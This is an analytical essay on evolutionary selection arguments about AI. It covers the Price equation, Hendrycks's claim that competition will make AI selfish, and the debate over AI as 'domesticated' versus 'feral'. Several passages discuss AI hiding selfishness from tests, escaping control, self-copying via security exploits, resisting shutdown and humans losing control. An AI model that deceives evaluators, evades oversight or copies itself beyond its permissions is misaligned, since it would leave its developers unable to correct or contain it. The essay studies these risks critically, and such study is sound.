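# Selection-pressure arguments about AI: what competition favours, and when that is taken for fate or for permission

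## What a selection argument is and what it needs

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow their reasoning from evolutionary biology. They argue that AI systems differ, that users, firms and armies copy the systems that do well and drop the others, and that in time most systems will therefore have the traits that help a system get copied. A selection argument is an inference like this, from what competition favours to what future AI systems, firms or societies will be like. It relies on a selection pressure, which exists when some variants systematically spread faster or survive longer than others because of their traits. Biologists call a variant's rate of spread its fitness. For AI, fitness is the rate at which anyone copies, keeps or imitates a system. It doesn't measure worth, since even spam has very high fitness.

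*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, opens with a short selection argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He argued that if developers fail to program artificial general intelligence correctly, natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else".

As it stands, that is a claim about what competition favours. Arguments of this sort often include two more claims. The first, the inevitability step, is that the favoured outcome will arrive whatever anyone does. The second, the acceptance step, is that an outcome is good, permissible or at least nobody's fault because competition produces it. Sutskever takes neither step in his sentence, which begins with an "if" about something developers do. The three claims need different support. Whether agents that cut corners spread faster than careful ones is a question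 about rates, which could be measured. Whether anyone can change those rates is a question about engineering and politics. Measuring how fast agents spread doesn't show whether a firm did wrong.

### The Lewontin conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles that do not depend on genes or any other particular mechanism: individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour, the different forms survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these principles hold. Writers on AI usually shorten the list to variation, retention and differences in fitness, and call these the Lewontin conditions.

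Lewontin originally required fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that this is too strict, because the trait has to be inherited but its advantage does not. Suppose tall people in one generation have more children, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects anyone's fertility. Lewontin's later versions require the trait, rather than fitness, to be inherited.

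The conditions do not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still takes over. Copying need not be accurate either, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a randomly chosen member of the population. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random, which matters for AI because engineers introduce most of the variation on purpose. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, stresses that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. This makes AI an unusual case of evolution but does not stop it from meeting the conditions.

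AI passes the test fairly easily. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes families of models that replicate through deployment and distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, even if none of them wants to reproduce.

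Passing the test shows little on its own, though. Boudry and Friederich call the conditions minimal and argue that processes that satisfy them can be Darwinian to different degrees. In the clearest biological cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, with small changes at each step. AI developers borrow ideas from every competitor at once, and sometimes they discard a design and start again. The more they do so, the more tangled the lines of descent become, and the less natural selection explains about the result.

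### The Price equation

The Lewontin conditions are silent on how much a trait will change, or in which direction. For that, evolutionary theorists use an equation that George Price devised around 1970. Price had large ambitions for it. In an essay that a journal printed two decades after his death, Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, looked forward to a single theory covering chemical, sociological and genetic selection, and every other kind too. The equation is short:

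Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The letter z stands for an individual's value on some trait, such as height in centimetres. For an AI agent, z could be 1 if the agent cuts corners and 0 if it doesn't. The bar means an average over the population and Δ means a change, so the left-hand side is the change in the population's average trait value over one round of copying. The letter w is relative fitness, the number of copies an individual leaves (counting itself, if it survives) divided by the average number across the population, so w averages 1.

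The selection part of the equation, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when there is no overall tendency. The other term is the transmission part. In it, Δz is the gap between an individual's trait value and the average value among its copies, and E averages over all the original individuals. Multiplying by w gives more weight to those with many copies. The transmission part is zero when copying is perfect.

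In the derivation, individual i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, so the old average is the sum of qᵢzᵢ. After copying, its descendants make up a share qᵢwᵢ and their trait averages zᵢ + Δzᵢ, so the new average is the sum of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old average leaves the sum of qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ plus the sum of qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ. The first sum is the covariance, because w averages 1, and the second is the transmission term.

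The Price equation contains no facts about nature. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes it as simply a notation for change. It holds for any population in which we can match descendants to ancestors, so we can't forecast anything with it until we supply the values of w and Δz. Any evidence that AI will turn out selfish must therefore come from those values, not from the equation.

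### A worked example

Suppose half the AI agents in a market are cautious and the other half cut corners, say by skipping a slow safety check. The corner-cutters finish sooner, so users copy them 1.1 times as fast as the cautious agents. In one round, every 50 corner-cutters become 55 while every 50 cautious agents stay at 50. The corner-cutters' share rises from 50% to 55/105, or 52.4%.

In Price's terms, average fitness is 1.05, so relative fitness is 1.1/1.05 = 1.048 for the corner-cutters and 1/1.05 = 0.952 for the rest. The covariance is 0.024. Because copies are exact, the transmission term is zero, so the corner-cutters' share rises by 2.4 percentage points. Over ten rounds the ratio of corner-cutters to cautious agents grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, about 2.59, which brings the corner-cutters' share to 2.59/3.59, or about 72%.

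If an auditor now catches and withdraws 20% of the corner-cutters each round, the remaining ones still spread 1.1 times as fast, but the group as a whole multiplies by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 per round. After ten rounds, its share is down to about 22%. The temptation to cut corners is unchanged, but the covariance has changed sign because fitness counts withdrawals as well as copies. The break-even point is where 1.1 × (1 − d) = 1, with d the fraction of corner-cutters the auditor catches, so d is about 9%. An auditor who catches only 10% therefore still makes their share shrink, though only slowly.

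Retraining acts through the transmission term, the other half of the equation. Suppose no corner-cutters are caught, so they keep their whole advantage, but developers retrain each new copy before release and this corrects 10% of the corner-cutting ones. After one round, the corner-cutters' share is 52.4% × 0.9 = 47.1%. The covariance is still +0.024, but the transmission term is −0.052, so the share falls overall.

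| What happens each round | Corner-cutters' share after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 52.4% | 72% |
| Auditors withdraw 9.1% of corner-cutters | 50% | 50% |
| Auditors withdraw 20% of corner-cutters | 46.8% | 22% |
| Retraining corrects 10% of corner-cutting copies | 47.1% | 31% |

The Lewontin conditions are enough for selection to operate on a trait, but not for the trait to spread. If retraining corrects only 5% of the corner-cutting copies, for example, their share falls to 45% and stays there, even though the agents still vary, the corner-cutters still spread faster, and 95% of their copies inherit the habit. Godfrey-Smith discusses a counterexample of the same type from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealth runs in families and richer people have more children, but children tend to end up a little poorer than their parents. With the right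 numbers, average wealth never changes.

This toy example assumes that auditors catch corner-cutters at random. In practice some would hide better than others, and selection would then act on hiding too. The example also starts at 50%, where selection changes a share fastest. The covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait times the trait's variance, so selection is slow when nearly everyone is alike. With the same 1.1 advantage, a share starting at 1% would take about 48 rounds to reach half the market.

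But the environment and the copying process also settle the direction of selection in cases with real data. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments on self-copying RNA molecules in which a mutant that resisted a copying-slowing chemical was fitter only when that chemical was present. With the chemical, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes.

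People who agree that AI is under selection can therefore disagree completely about where it leads. Sutskever expected systems that put their own survival first. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that because people select AI for usefulness, it will become submissive, and that the danger is flattery that confirms users in unhealthy or unrealistic beliefs. The two views differ on what gets a system copied, and the logic of selection can't settle that.

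### Four levels

The word "competition" in these arguments can refer to at least four different things, and the sources often slide between them.

In training, the variants are behaviours. A developer's scoring rule rewards some outputs, and the tendencies that produced them grow stronger. Among models in use, the variants are whole systems, and customers and developers decide which to deploy, adapt or imitate. Among firms, those that release products sooner may attract customers and investment, while rivals copy their methods or fail. At the largest scale, the variants are states or systems of values, which spread by growth, conquest, conversion and imitation.

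Lewontin held that the same principles apply at any level where there is variation, reproduction and heritability, from molecules to ecosystems. He also complained that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection above and below the individual organism but almost no direct evidence for it. His complaint is relevant to AI because the principles fit less well as the units get bigger. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, by the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), uses Price's technical definition of selection to describe selection in social life. But a firm that goes bankrupt leaves the population without anything being copied, and Godfrey-Smith regards such pure culling as a fragment of natural selection at best. Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies among the marginal cases, because these grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction.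 There are also only about two hundred states, a small population for any statistical tendency to work on.

Levels of selection also differ in speed. In Godfrey-Smith's example, two types of organism each leave two offspring, but one type does so every day and the other every two days. The faster type takes over, although both have the same number of offspring per parent. A training run can adjust behaviours thousands of times before a customer chooses between two models, and customers may switch models many times before a government falls. Pressure at the fast levels can therefore have large effects before the slow levels respond.

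Selection at different levels can favour different traits. Lewontin's clearest example is a red mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*. Inside the cell, the mutant particles suppress the normal ones and multiply, but a fungus that has only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant while selection among fungi favours the normal type, and both persist. Similarly, an AI agent that flatters its users could spread quickly from one user to the next until the firm that sells it loses a lawsuit. So an argument from competition among firms to the character of AI models also has to show that a firm does better when its models have the trait in question. This is obvious for some traits, such as speed, but far from obvious for others, such as resisting shutdown, since customers may well want an off-switch.

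### Choice, learning and instrumental convergence

Bad outcomes under competition can come from deliberate choice as well as from selection. If a board calculates that a safety team costs more than it earns and closes it, the board has made a choice, and a company with no rivals could make the same one. Selection can produce the same outcome without anyone making that calculation. For example, some firms happen to keep their safety teams, those firms grow more slowly, and ten years later most surviving firms have no safety team.

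In practice, natural and artificial selection mix. Each customer who picks the faster agent chooses deliberately, but nobody decides that 72% of all agents should cut corners. Godfrey-Smith notes that biological theory doesn't need a sharp line between the two, since preference and choice play a part in many cases of both. For AI the distinction matters in practice, because people who set the criterion of success can change it. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans impose the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Most AI today is much closer to the breeder scenario. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects this to hold at first even for AI systems that design their own successors, because humans will still decide which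 systems get computing resources.

Learning is harder to separate from selection. When a network trains, no variant dies or multiplies; one set of parameters changes. But Frank shows that the algebra is the same. As the variation in a population shrinks towards zero, Price's covariance term becomes a step along a slope of performance, which is how standard training methods update a single model. This justifies speaking of "selection" for behaviours during training, provided the word describes only the mathematical form of the change and not a struggle between rival organisms inside the network. Learning can also enter the equation in a different place. In the worked example, retraining acted on the copies and worked against selection throughout.

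Selection is most often confused with instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a reason to seek power because money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost anything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) takes the standard statement of this claim from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's version requires only one AI system with a goal and the ability to plan, without any copying or competitors. Selection arguments require a population, but the systems in it don't need goals. For example, a program that makes no plans can spread because people find it awkward to uninstall.

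Evidence against one argument therefore often doesn't weaken the other. A worldwide monopoly would end selection among rival developers' models, but a planner would still have reason to seek more resources if it saw a use for them. Proof that AI systems have no stable goals would refute the instrumental convergence argument without affecting the selection argument.

Thorstad's own criticism shows how the two might still combine. He splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power would help agents reach their goals and the claim that agents will actually pursue it. The second does not follow from the first. Thorstad observes that money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To support fears of human disempowerment, the thesis would have to make the still stronger claim that agents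 are likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He finds that the leading arguments don't establish this.

A defender could try to fill the gap with a selection argument. If some agents have scruples and others don't, and the unscrupulous ones get copied more, then what a typical agent would do now matters less, because unscrupulous agents will become more common. This reply is coherent, but it depends on everything the worked example did. Somebody still has to show that seeking power gets a system copied more often, after counting the users who notice and switch it off.

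### Butler and his successors

These arguments are older than computers. In July 1860, less than a year after *On the Origin of Species* was published, the American botanist Asa Gray compared natural selection to the way people improve their boats by keeping the best sorts for each use and letting the others go out of service. The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies this as perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Gray meant the analogy to explain Darwin's theory, but three years later Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, used it to make a forecast.

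Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* contains most of the modern debate. It was printed as a letter in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius. Butler wrote that usefulness to people does among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants. People keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and so are creating their own successors. He takes the inevitability step when he says that machine rule is "simply a question of time". He also comes close to the acceptance step, arguing that humans will probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals and that the machines will treat them kindly, because machines depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them. But he then calls for the destruction of every machine on earth, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

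It is hard to judge how serious Butler was, and commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him. But in the letter, his hope that machines will treat humans kindly clearly depends on humans controlling how machines reproduce. He first writes that this control will always stay in human hands, then concedes a few lines later that machines may develop reproductive organs of their own, because people would like nothing more. Lo and Zhao start from Butler's hope, but argue that AI's dependence on humans favours AI that helps them only if human support goes to the systems that help.

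Butler's contemporary, the economist Alfred Marshall, was more hopeful. In a talk at Cambridge around 1867, he imagined machines that built others like themselves with slight variations, so that those best at finding fuel would last longest. He thought selection among them might produce cooperation, sympathy and even moral character. Butler became gloomier, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) the machines live as parasites on people's taste for material comfort. In 1879, George Eliot imagined a planet full of intricate machine activity with nobody conscious to enjoy it.

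The modern versions add mechanisms to these pictures. In a 1991 essay that Lo and Zhao count among the forerunners of their work, Farmer and Belin warned that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve out of human control and urged people to shape its evolution early. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied the Lewontin conditions to competition among AI developers and argued that the winners would be selfish systems.

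## The argument that natural selection will make AI selfish

The modern debate is mostly about an argument that Hendrycks made in 2023. It has three premises:

1. AI development meets the Lewontin conditions, so natural selection will act on AI systems.
2. Selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition and the AI systems' own behaviour weaken human safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the special conditions under which it produces altruism are unlikely to hold between AIs and humans.

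Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He adds that humanity could lose control of its future if these agents are also more intelligent than people.

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects. An organism or an AI system is selfish if it behaves in ways that increase its own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, first infects an ant and, without any plan or malice, makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. This definition makes sense in biology, but it is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, and the same standard would make a combine harvester selfish. It's fairly easy to show that AI will be selfish in this sense, but harder to establish the frightening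 conclusion that AI systems will deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off.

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that AI meets the Lewontin conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects many different AIs because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. He also points out that traits carry over even without direct copying, because a firm training a new model from scratch still reuses the architectures, data and training environments that worked last time.

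The claim that selection may dominate is more contentious. Hendrycks supports it with a story in which companies give AI agents broad goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do a few things the stricter agents can't, so it wins whenever a crime is profitable and undetectable. Rivals then copy it. Supervisors who have gone months without correcting their agents stop checking them, because checking costs money. Firms and countries that hold back fall behind. Eventually AIs design their own successors, possibly many generations within minutes, and the original designers' intentions hardly matter.

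In this story, a system is more likely to spread if it is useful, merely seems useful, or is hard to remove. A company will more readily drop an AI that is easy to switch off than one built into its daily operations. Influence also helps, since an agent with more resources can do more for its owner and can persuade other people to adopt it.

The step about constraints is weaker than it looks, because more options help an agent only if using them is still profitable after fines, lawsuits and lost customers, as in the worked example with the auditors. Weak constraints can also put customers off directly, since an agent that would break the law for its owner might cheat its owner too. Many firms would pay extra for one that wouldn't. Hendrycks gives no rates for any of this, so the economist Tyler Cowen's demand that people who predict AI catastrophe produce a formal model applies to him too.

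### Has competition already made AI less safe?

Hendrycks thinks the history of AI already shows safety losing out to performance. He starts with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers could read its rules, each component had a known function, and mathematical theory explained why it worked. Twenty years later, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. It became far stronger, but nobody could tell why it chose a move. Large language models then picked up arithmetic and coding without anyone planning it, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks says developers gave up transparency and control at each step because they were competing to build the most impressive system.

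The trend is real, but it's poor evidence for Hendrycks's conclusion. A laboratory with no rivals would also have abandoned hand-written rules, because nobody could get them to hold a conversation. To show that competition was responsible, he would have to compare AI from more and less competitive settings, and he doesn't. The properties that disappeared are also poor measures of selfishness. Transparency helps people notice a selfish system, but a system isn't selfish just because it's opaque. Deep Blue was safe largely because it could only play chess.

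There is also evidence against the argument. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that pressure to release new models has pushed companies to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Newer models do better on alignment tests, though these only measure how a model behaves while it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich add that aviation and nuclear power became safer while firms in those industries competed. They also accept that researchers have already reported deceptive and manipulative behaviour in AI that its programmers did not explicitly intend. So developers understand their systems less well than IBM understood Deep Blue, but the record doesn't show that competition has been making those systems selfish.

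### Why altruism may not extend to humans

Evolution has also produced much altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for neighbours that failed to feed, and worker ants never reproduce. Hendrycks therefore has to explain why evolving AIs wouldn't be similarly kind to people, so he goes through the mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature.

Under Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for kin selection, a tendency to help relatives spreads if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI and a human r is practically zero, so no benefit is large enough, but between two exact copies of a model r is 1, so any help whose benefit exceeds its cost can spread. Hendrycks therefore expects kinship to make AIs favour each other. He notes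 that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

Reciprocity has a similar condition. In the simplest repeated exchange, helping benefits the helper if w × b > c, where w is the chance of another meeting and b is now the value of the help returned. Hendrycks thinks that people will eventually have so little to offer that b falls towards zero. Reputation fails for the same reason, because a good reputation among humans is only as valuable as what humans can give. AIs might still reciprocate with one another and leave people out.

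Groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of cheats, and Darwin thought this had happened with human tribes. But a mixed group of humans and AIs would beat a group made up only of AIs only if the humans contributed something. Competition between groups can also make their members more hostile to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack chimpanzees outside it.

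A very intelligent AI might also reason its way to morality. This would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, AIs choose to act on them, and humans benefit when they do. Hendrycks thinks each of these conditions might not hold. For example, an AI that maximised total pleasure might decide that humans take up space and energy that machines could turn into more pleasure.

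He is more hopeful about enforcement. Humans and some other animals restrain bullies by ganging up on them, and he proposes institutions that work the same way, along with better training objectives and an artificial conscience. But enforcement works only while the enforcers can catch and stop offenders, and he doubts that humans could do this for long against systems that anticipate their moves.

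Most of this is right about AIs that no longer need people. But today people supply AIs with chips, electricity, money and permission to operate, so the benefit b in the reciprocity condition is enormous. It reaches zero only after AIs can do without human support. By then people would already have lost most of their control, so the failure of reciprocity can't explain how they lose it. Hendrycks's list also leaves out the main reason dogs are friendly to humans, which is that people killed the ones that bit and bred from the ones that didn't. This worked even though dogs aren't our kin and don't reason about morality.

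### The breeding objection

The main objection to the argument, from Boudry and Friederich, rests on the fact that the Lewontin conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and gentle dogs have more puppies because breeders prefer them. Dog breeding therefore meets all the conditions, and it has produced an animal known for its loyalty. Natural selection in this minimal sense can produce almost any character, depending on which traits lead to more offspring.

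The argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development clearly involves natural selection in the minimal sense that includes dog breeding, but selfishness is the usual result of *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever survives and breeds spreads. Hendrycks anticipated this distinction and explained in an appendix that he ignored it because it has little theoretical importance in biology. His critics agree that selection occurs either way, but argue that which traits result depends on whether the selection is blind.

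This shows that the argument is invalid as it stands, but its conclusion could still be true. Hendrycks could reply that competition will make human choice so hurried, careless or short-sighted that AI development will work much like blind selection. His argument would then depend almost entirely on the claim that selection may dominate. His examples of lions and liver flukes would give it very little support, because those animals evolved without anyone breeding them.

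The two philosophers use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" to describe how close AI development is to blind evolution. It places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. One dimension is the accuracy of copying. In cells with a nucleus, proofreading and repair generally leave at most one mutation per ten billion DNA letters copied in each generation. Digital copying can also be nearly exact, and it's unclear whether copying errors or deliberate changes by designers will supply most of the variation in AI. Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, or roughly whether small changes in design have small effects on success.

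Another dimension is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on its circumstances. In Hendrycks's history of web browsers, Internet Explorer spread partly because some websites required it and Microsoft stopped users from removing it. An AI model can likewise spread because its maker also owns the most popular office software, and its success is then little evidence of the model's character.

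But Boudry and Friederich regard intelligent direction as the most important dimension. Engineers can direct variation by trying changes they expect to work, and direct selection by choosing what to keep. Directing selection matters more. A breeder whose puppies vary by chance can still produce a gentle breed by choosing which ones reproduce.

They define domestication accordingly, as human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own "go feral", and blind selection takes over again. Current AI is domesticated by this definition. People at OpenAI decided what to build, test and release; GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

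| | Wild animals | Pedigree dogs | AI models today | Self-copying AI with no overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Mutation and recombination | Engineers and training | Copying errors or the AI's own changes |
| Who controls copying | Nobody | Breeders | Developers and users | Nobody, unless the AIs plan it |
| What spreads | Whatever survives and breeds | What breeders like | What developers and users like | Whatever keeps running and copying itself |

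They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an AI that an army bred to kill efficiently would be very dangerous even though the army fully controlled its reproduction. They also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion: if advanced AIs competed for survival over many generations with nobody supervising their reproduction, selfish and domineering ones would probably result. They suggest that even then, intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to a blind process. That may be true, but it wouldn't help humans if the AIs' plans left them out.

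### Can a breeder be fooled?

Unlike dogs being bred, an advanced AI might know what its designers are selecting for, so a selfish one could behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Boudry and Friederich reply that this threatens to make the argument circular. Selection is supposed to explain where the selfishness comes from, but an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that a Darwinian version would need many generations of AIs, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

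The objection that the argument is circular doesn't quite work, because natural selection explains why a trait spreads once some individuals have it, not how it first appears. The argument can therefore assume that a few variants are selfish, as long as they have a plausible source. They could arise by accident in training, or by imitating the selfish people in the training data. A variant also doesn't need a hidden motive to hide its selfishness.

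Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variants of a model. Of these, 900 are harmless, 80 are openly selfish, and 20 are selfish only in situations that the tests don't cover. The developer discards 95% of the openly selfish variants but keeps the other 20 because it can't distinguish them from the harmless ones. That leaves 900 harmless variants, 4 openly selfish ones and 20 whose selfishness the tests miss. Selection has cut the share of selfish variants from 10% to 2.6%. But the tests now miss five out of six of the remaining selfish variants, compared with one in five before, even though no variant needed to understand the tests.

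The example also shows that the two philosophers are partly right, because the hidden type is still only about 2% of the population and stays there unless it has some other advantage. If users copied it 1.1 times as fast as the harmless type, it would take about 40 rounds to become equally common. Anyone who predicts selfish AI has to explain where that advantage comes from and why nobody notices in the meantime. However, the selfishness doesn't have to grow a little in every generation, as complicated adaptations usually do. A type that already exists can become more common, as the faster-dividing bacteria did in Lewontin's broth.

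The two philosophers give a similar reply to the worry that selection may be effectively blind if engineers can't see why a model behaves as it does. Breeders, they answer, worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. New varieties of potato often turned out to be poisonous, but the breeders were still selecting for what they wanted. This is a good answer to the claim that opacity itself favours selfishness, but as the potatoes show, unwanted traits can still come along with wanted ones.

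### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry addressed the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They discuss "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their breeder scenario is roughly what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, and their ecosystem scenario is what those two call going feral. The standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, an artificial world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites, although the programs had almost no intelligence.

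Both camps accept that it matters a great deal who controls reproduction, but Müller and colleagues believe AI development is already edging from breeding towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves its own ability to write code. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests that version on programming problems, and repeats the process. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because humans chose the problems and success on them largely determines which agents have descendants. He is right on the definition both sides use, though the machine shows that a human breeder may have little to do once the test is in place.

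Their more serious objection is that AI is a bad candidate for breeding. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, compares AI with cattle and maize. Farmers bred these for traits that had no effect on people's ability to control their reproduction; giving more milk, for example, does not help a cow escape. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive its owners and escape. Escaping control could therefore be a correlated trait, one that changes because it is linked to the trait people are selecting for.

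Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. He says more ability doesn't create a desire to escape. This misses part of the objection, which is also about the ability to escape. A program needs skill at programming and computer security to copy itself elsewhere, and chess skill won't get it past a firewall. But the comparison with farming is also too simple. People did breed dogs for obedience, and they can train AI for obedience and ability at the same time. Whether control improves or deteriorates depends on whether obedience or ability advances faster.

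The PNAS paper also objects that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single breeder. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy and modify it, so many people with different aims do the selecting. Boudry thinks domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers, for example, shaped their crops without a central plan. He also thinks this variety of aims makes AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dogs became both poodles and pit bulls. That's plausible for traits on which people's preferences differ, but less so for a trait that helps a system whatever its users want, such as being hard to uninstall.

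Even when a company breeds AI for docility, others may undo its work. A social media platform may prefer whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals want AI that gets past filters. Boudry agrees, but says these harms come from human intentions, not blind evolution, just as tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive on purpose. He objects to calling such traits selfish. Saying that poodles' genes manipulate people into finding them cute adds nothing to the fact that people like fluffy dogs. His explanation is right, but it is less reassuring as a forecast, because a criminal who breeds AI to evade detection produces some of the traits that a feral system would need.

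### The reply, and the argument about precaution

A magazine version of Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and Boudry condensed the same arguments into a commentary for PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the paper he was commenting on, answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They say that people will have to judge complex AI by its "phenotype", a biologist's word for an organism's visible traits and behaviour, and argue that this makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find.

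Testing can miss rare failures that will occur once a model is widely used. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every million uses, at random. A developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If people then use the model a billion times, it will fail about a thousand times. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers will judge AI largely by behaviour and that this carries some risk, but says that the same was true of all breeding until recently. However, a dog with a rare, hidden flaw bites one person, while a flawed model can do harm on a much larger scale because a company can run it on millions of computers within an afternoon.

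In their reply, Müller and colleagues also point out that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that some got onto other machines by exploiting security weaknesses. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. That seems right, though an ecosystem needs more than copying. Selection can't favour some copies over others if they are all identical, which is why Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. For selection to begin, the copies would have to differ in ways that they pass on, and survive long enough for the differences to matter.

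Any imperfect attempt to wipe out an evolving population, including escaped AI, removes the easiest targets and leaves the ones that are hardest to kill, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Boudry accepts this. He thinks someone will probably release self-replicating AI at some point, by accident or on purpose, and that eradicating it completely would be very hard. But he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in one for decades, parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, and predators rarely eat all their prey. He mentions one exception in a footnote, that humans wiped out many of the large animals of the last ice age. In his view that was a contest between one clever species and many big, stupid ones, whereas feral AI would have to face domesticated AI working for people.

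Most arms races in nature are between species that evolved alongside each other at similar speeds. Mammoths, however, faced humans, who could invent new weapons within a lifetime. This exception matters because the worry about advanced AI is that it could put people in the mammoth's position. People's safety would then depend on whether the domesticated AIs were numerous, capable and loyal enough.

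Much of the remaining exchange is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible harm. They add that when the possibilities include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Rio wording doesn't require this, because deciding whether a measure is cost-effective involves weighing its costs. The reply also cites the "converging 'intuition'" of its own authors and Hendrycks as grounds for immediate regulation, although its title warns against leaving the threat to intuition.

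Boudry objects that precaution has often done harm by ignoring what people lose when they reject a technology. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of dirtier fuels, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which COVID caused far more often. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a special rule. But he doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge them, because the forecasts also depend on what it means for something to have goals, a question psychologists and biologists have studied for longer.

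The dispute matters less than its tone suggests for the most obvious measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Boudry supports this ban, which would burden few people because hardly anyone needs such agents. The PNAS paper goes much further, recommending "absolute and complete" centralised human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Taken literally, that would end freely downloadable models, a large loss to the people who use them. Whether such control is justified does depend on whether one weighs the harms against the benefits or plans for the worst.

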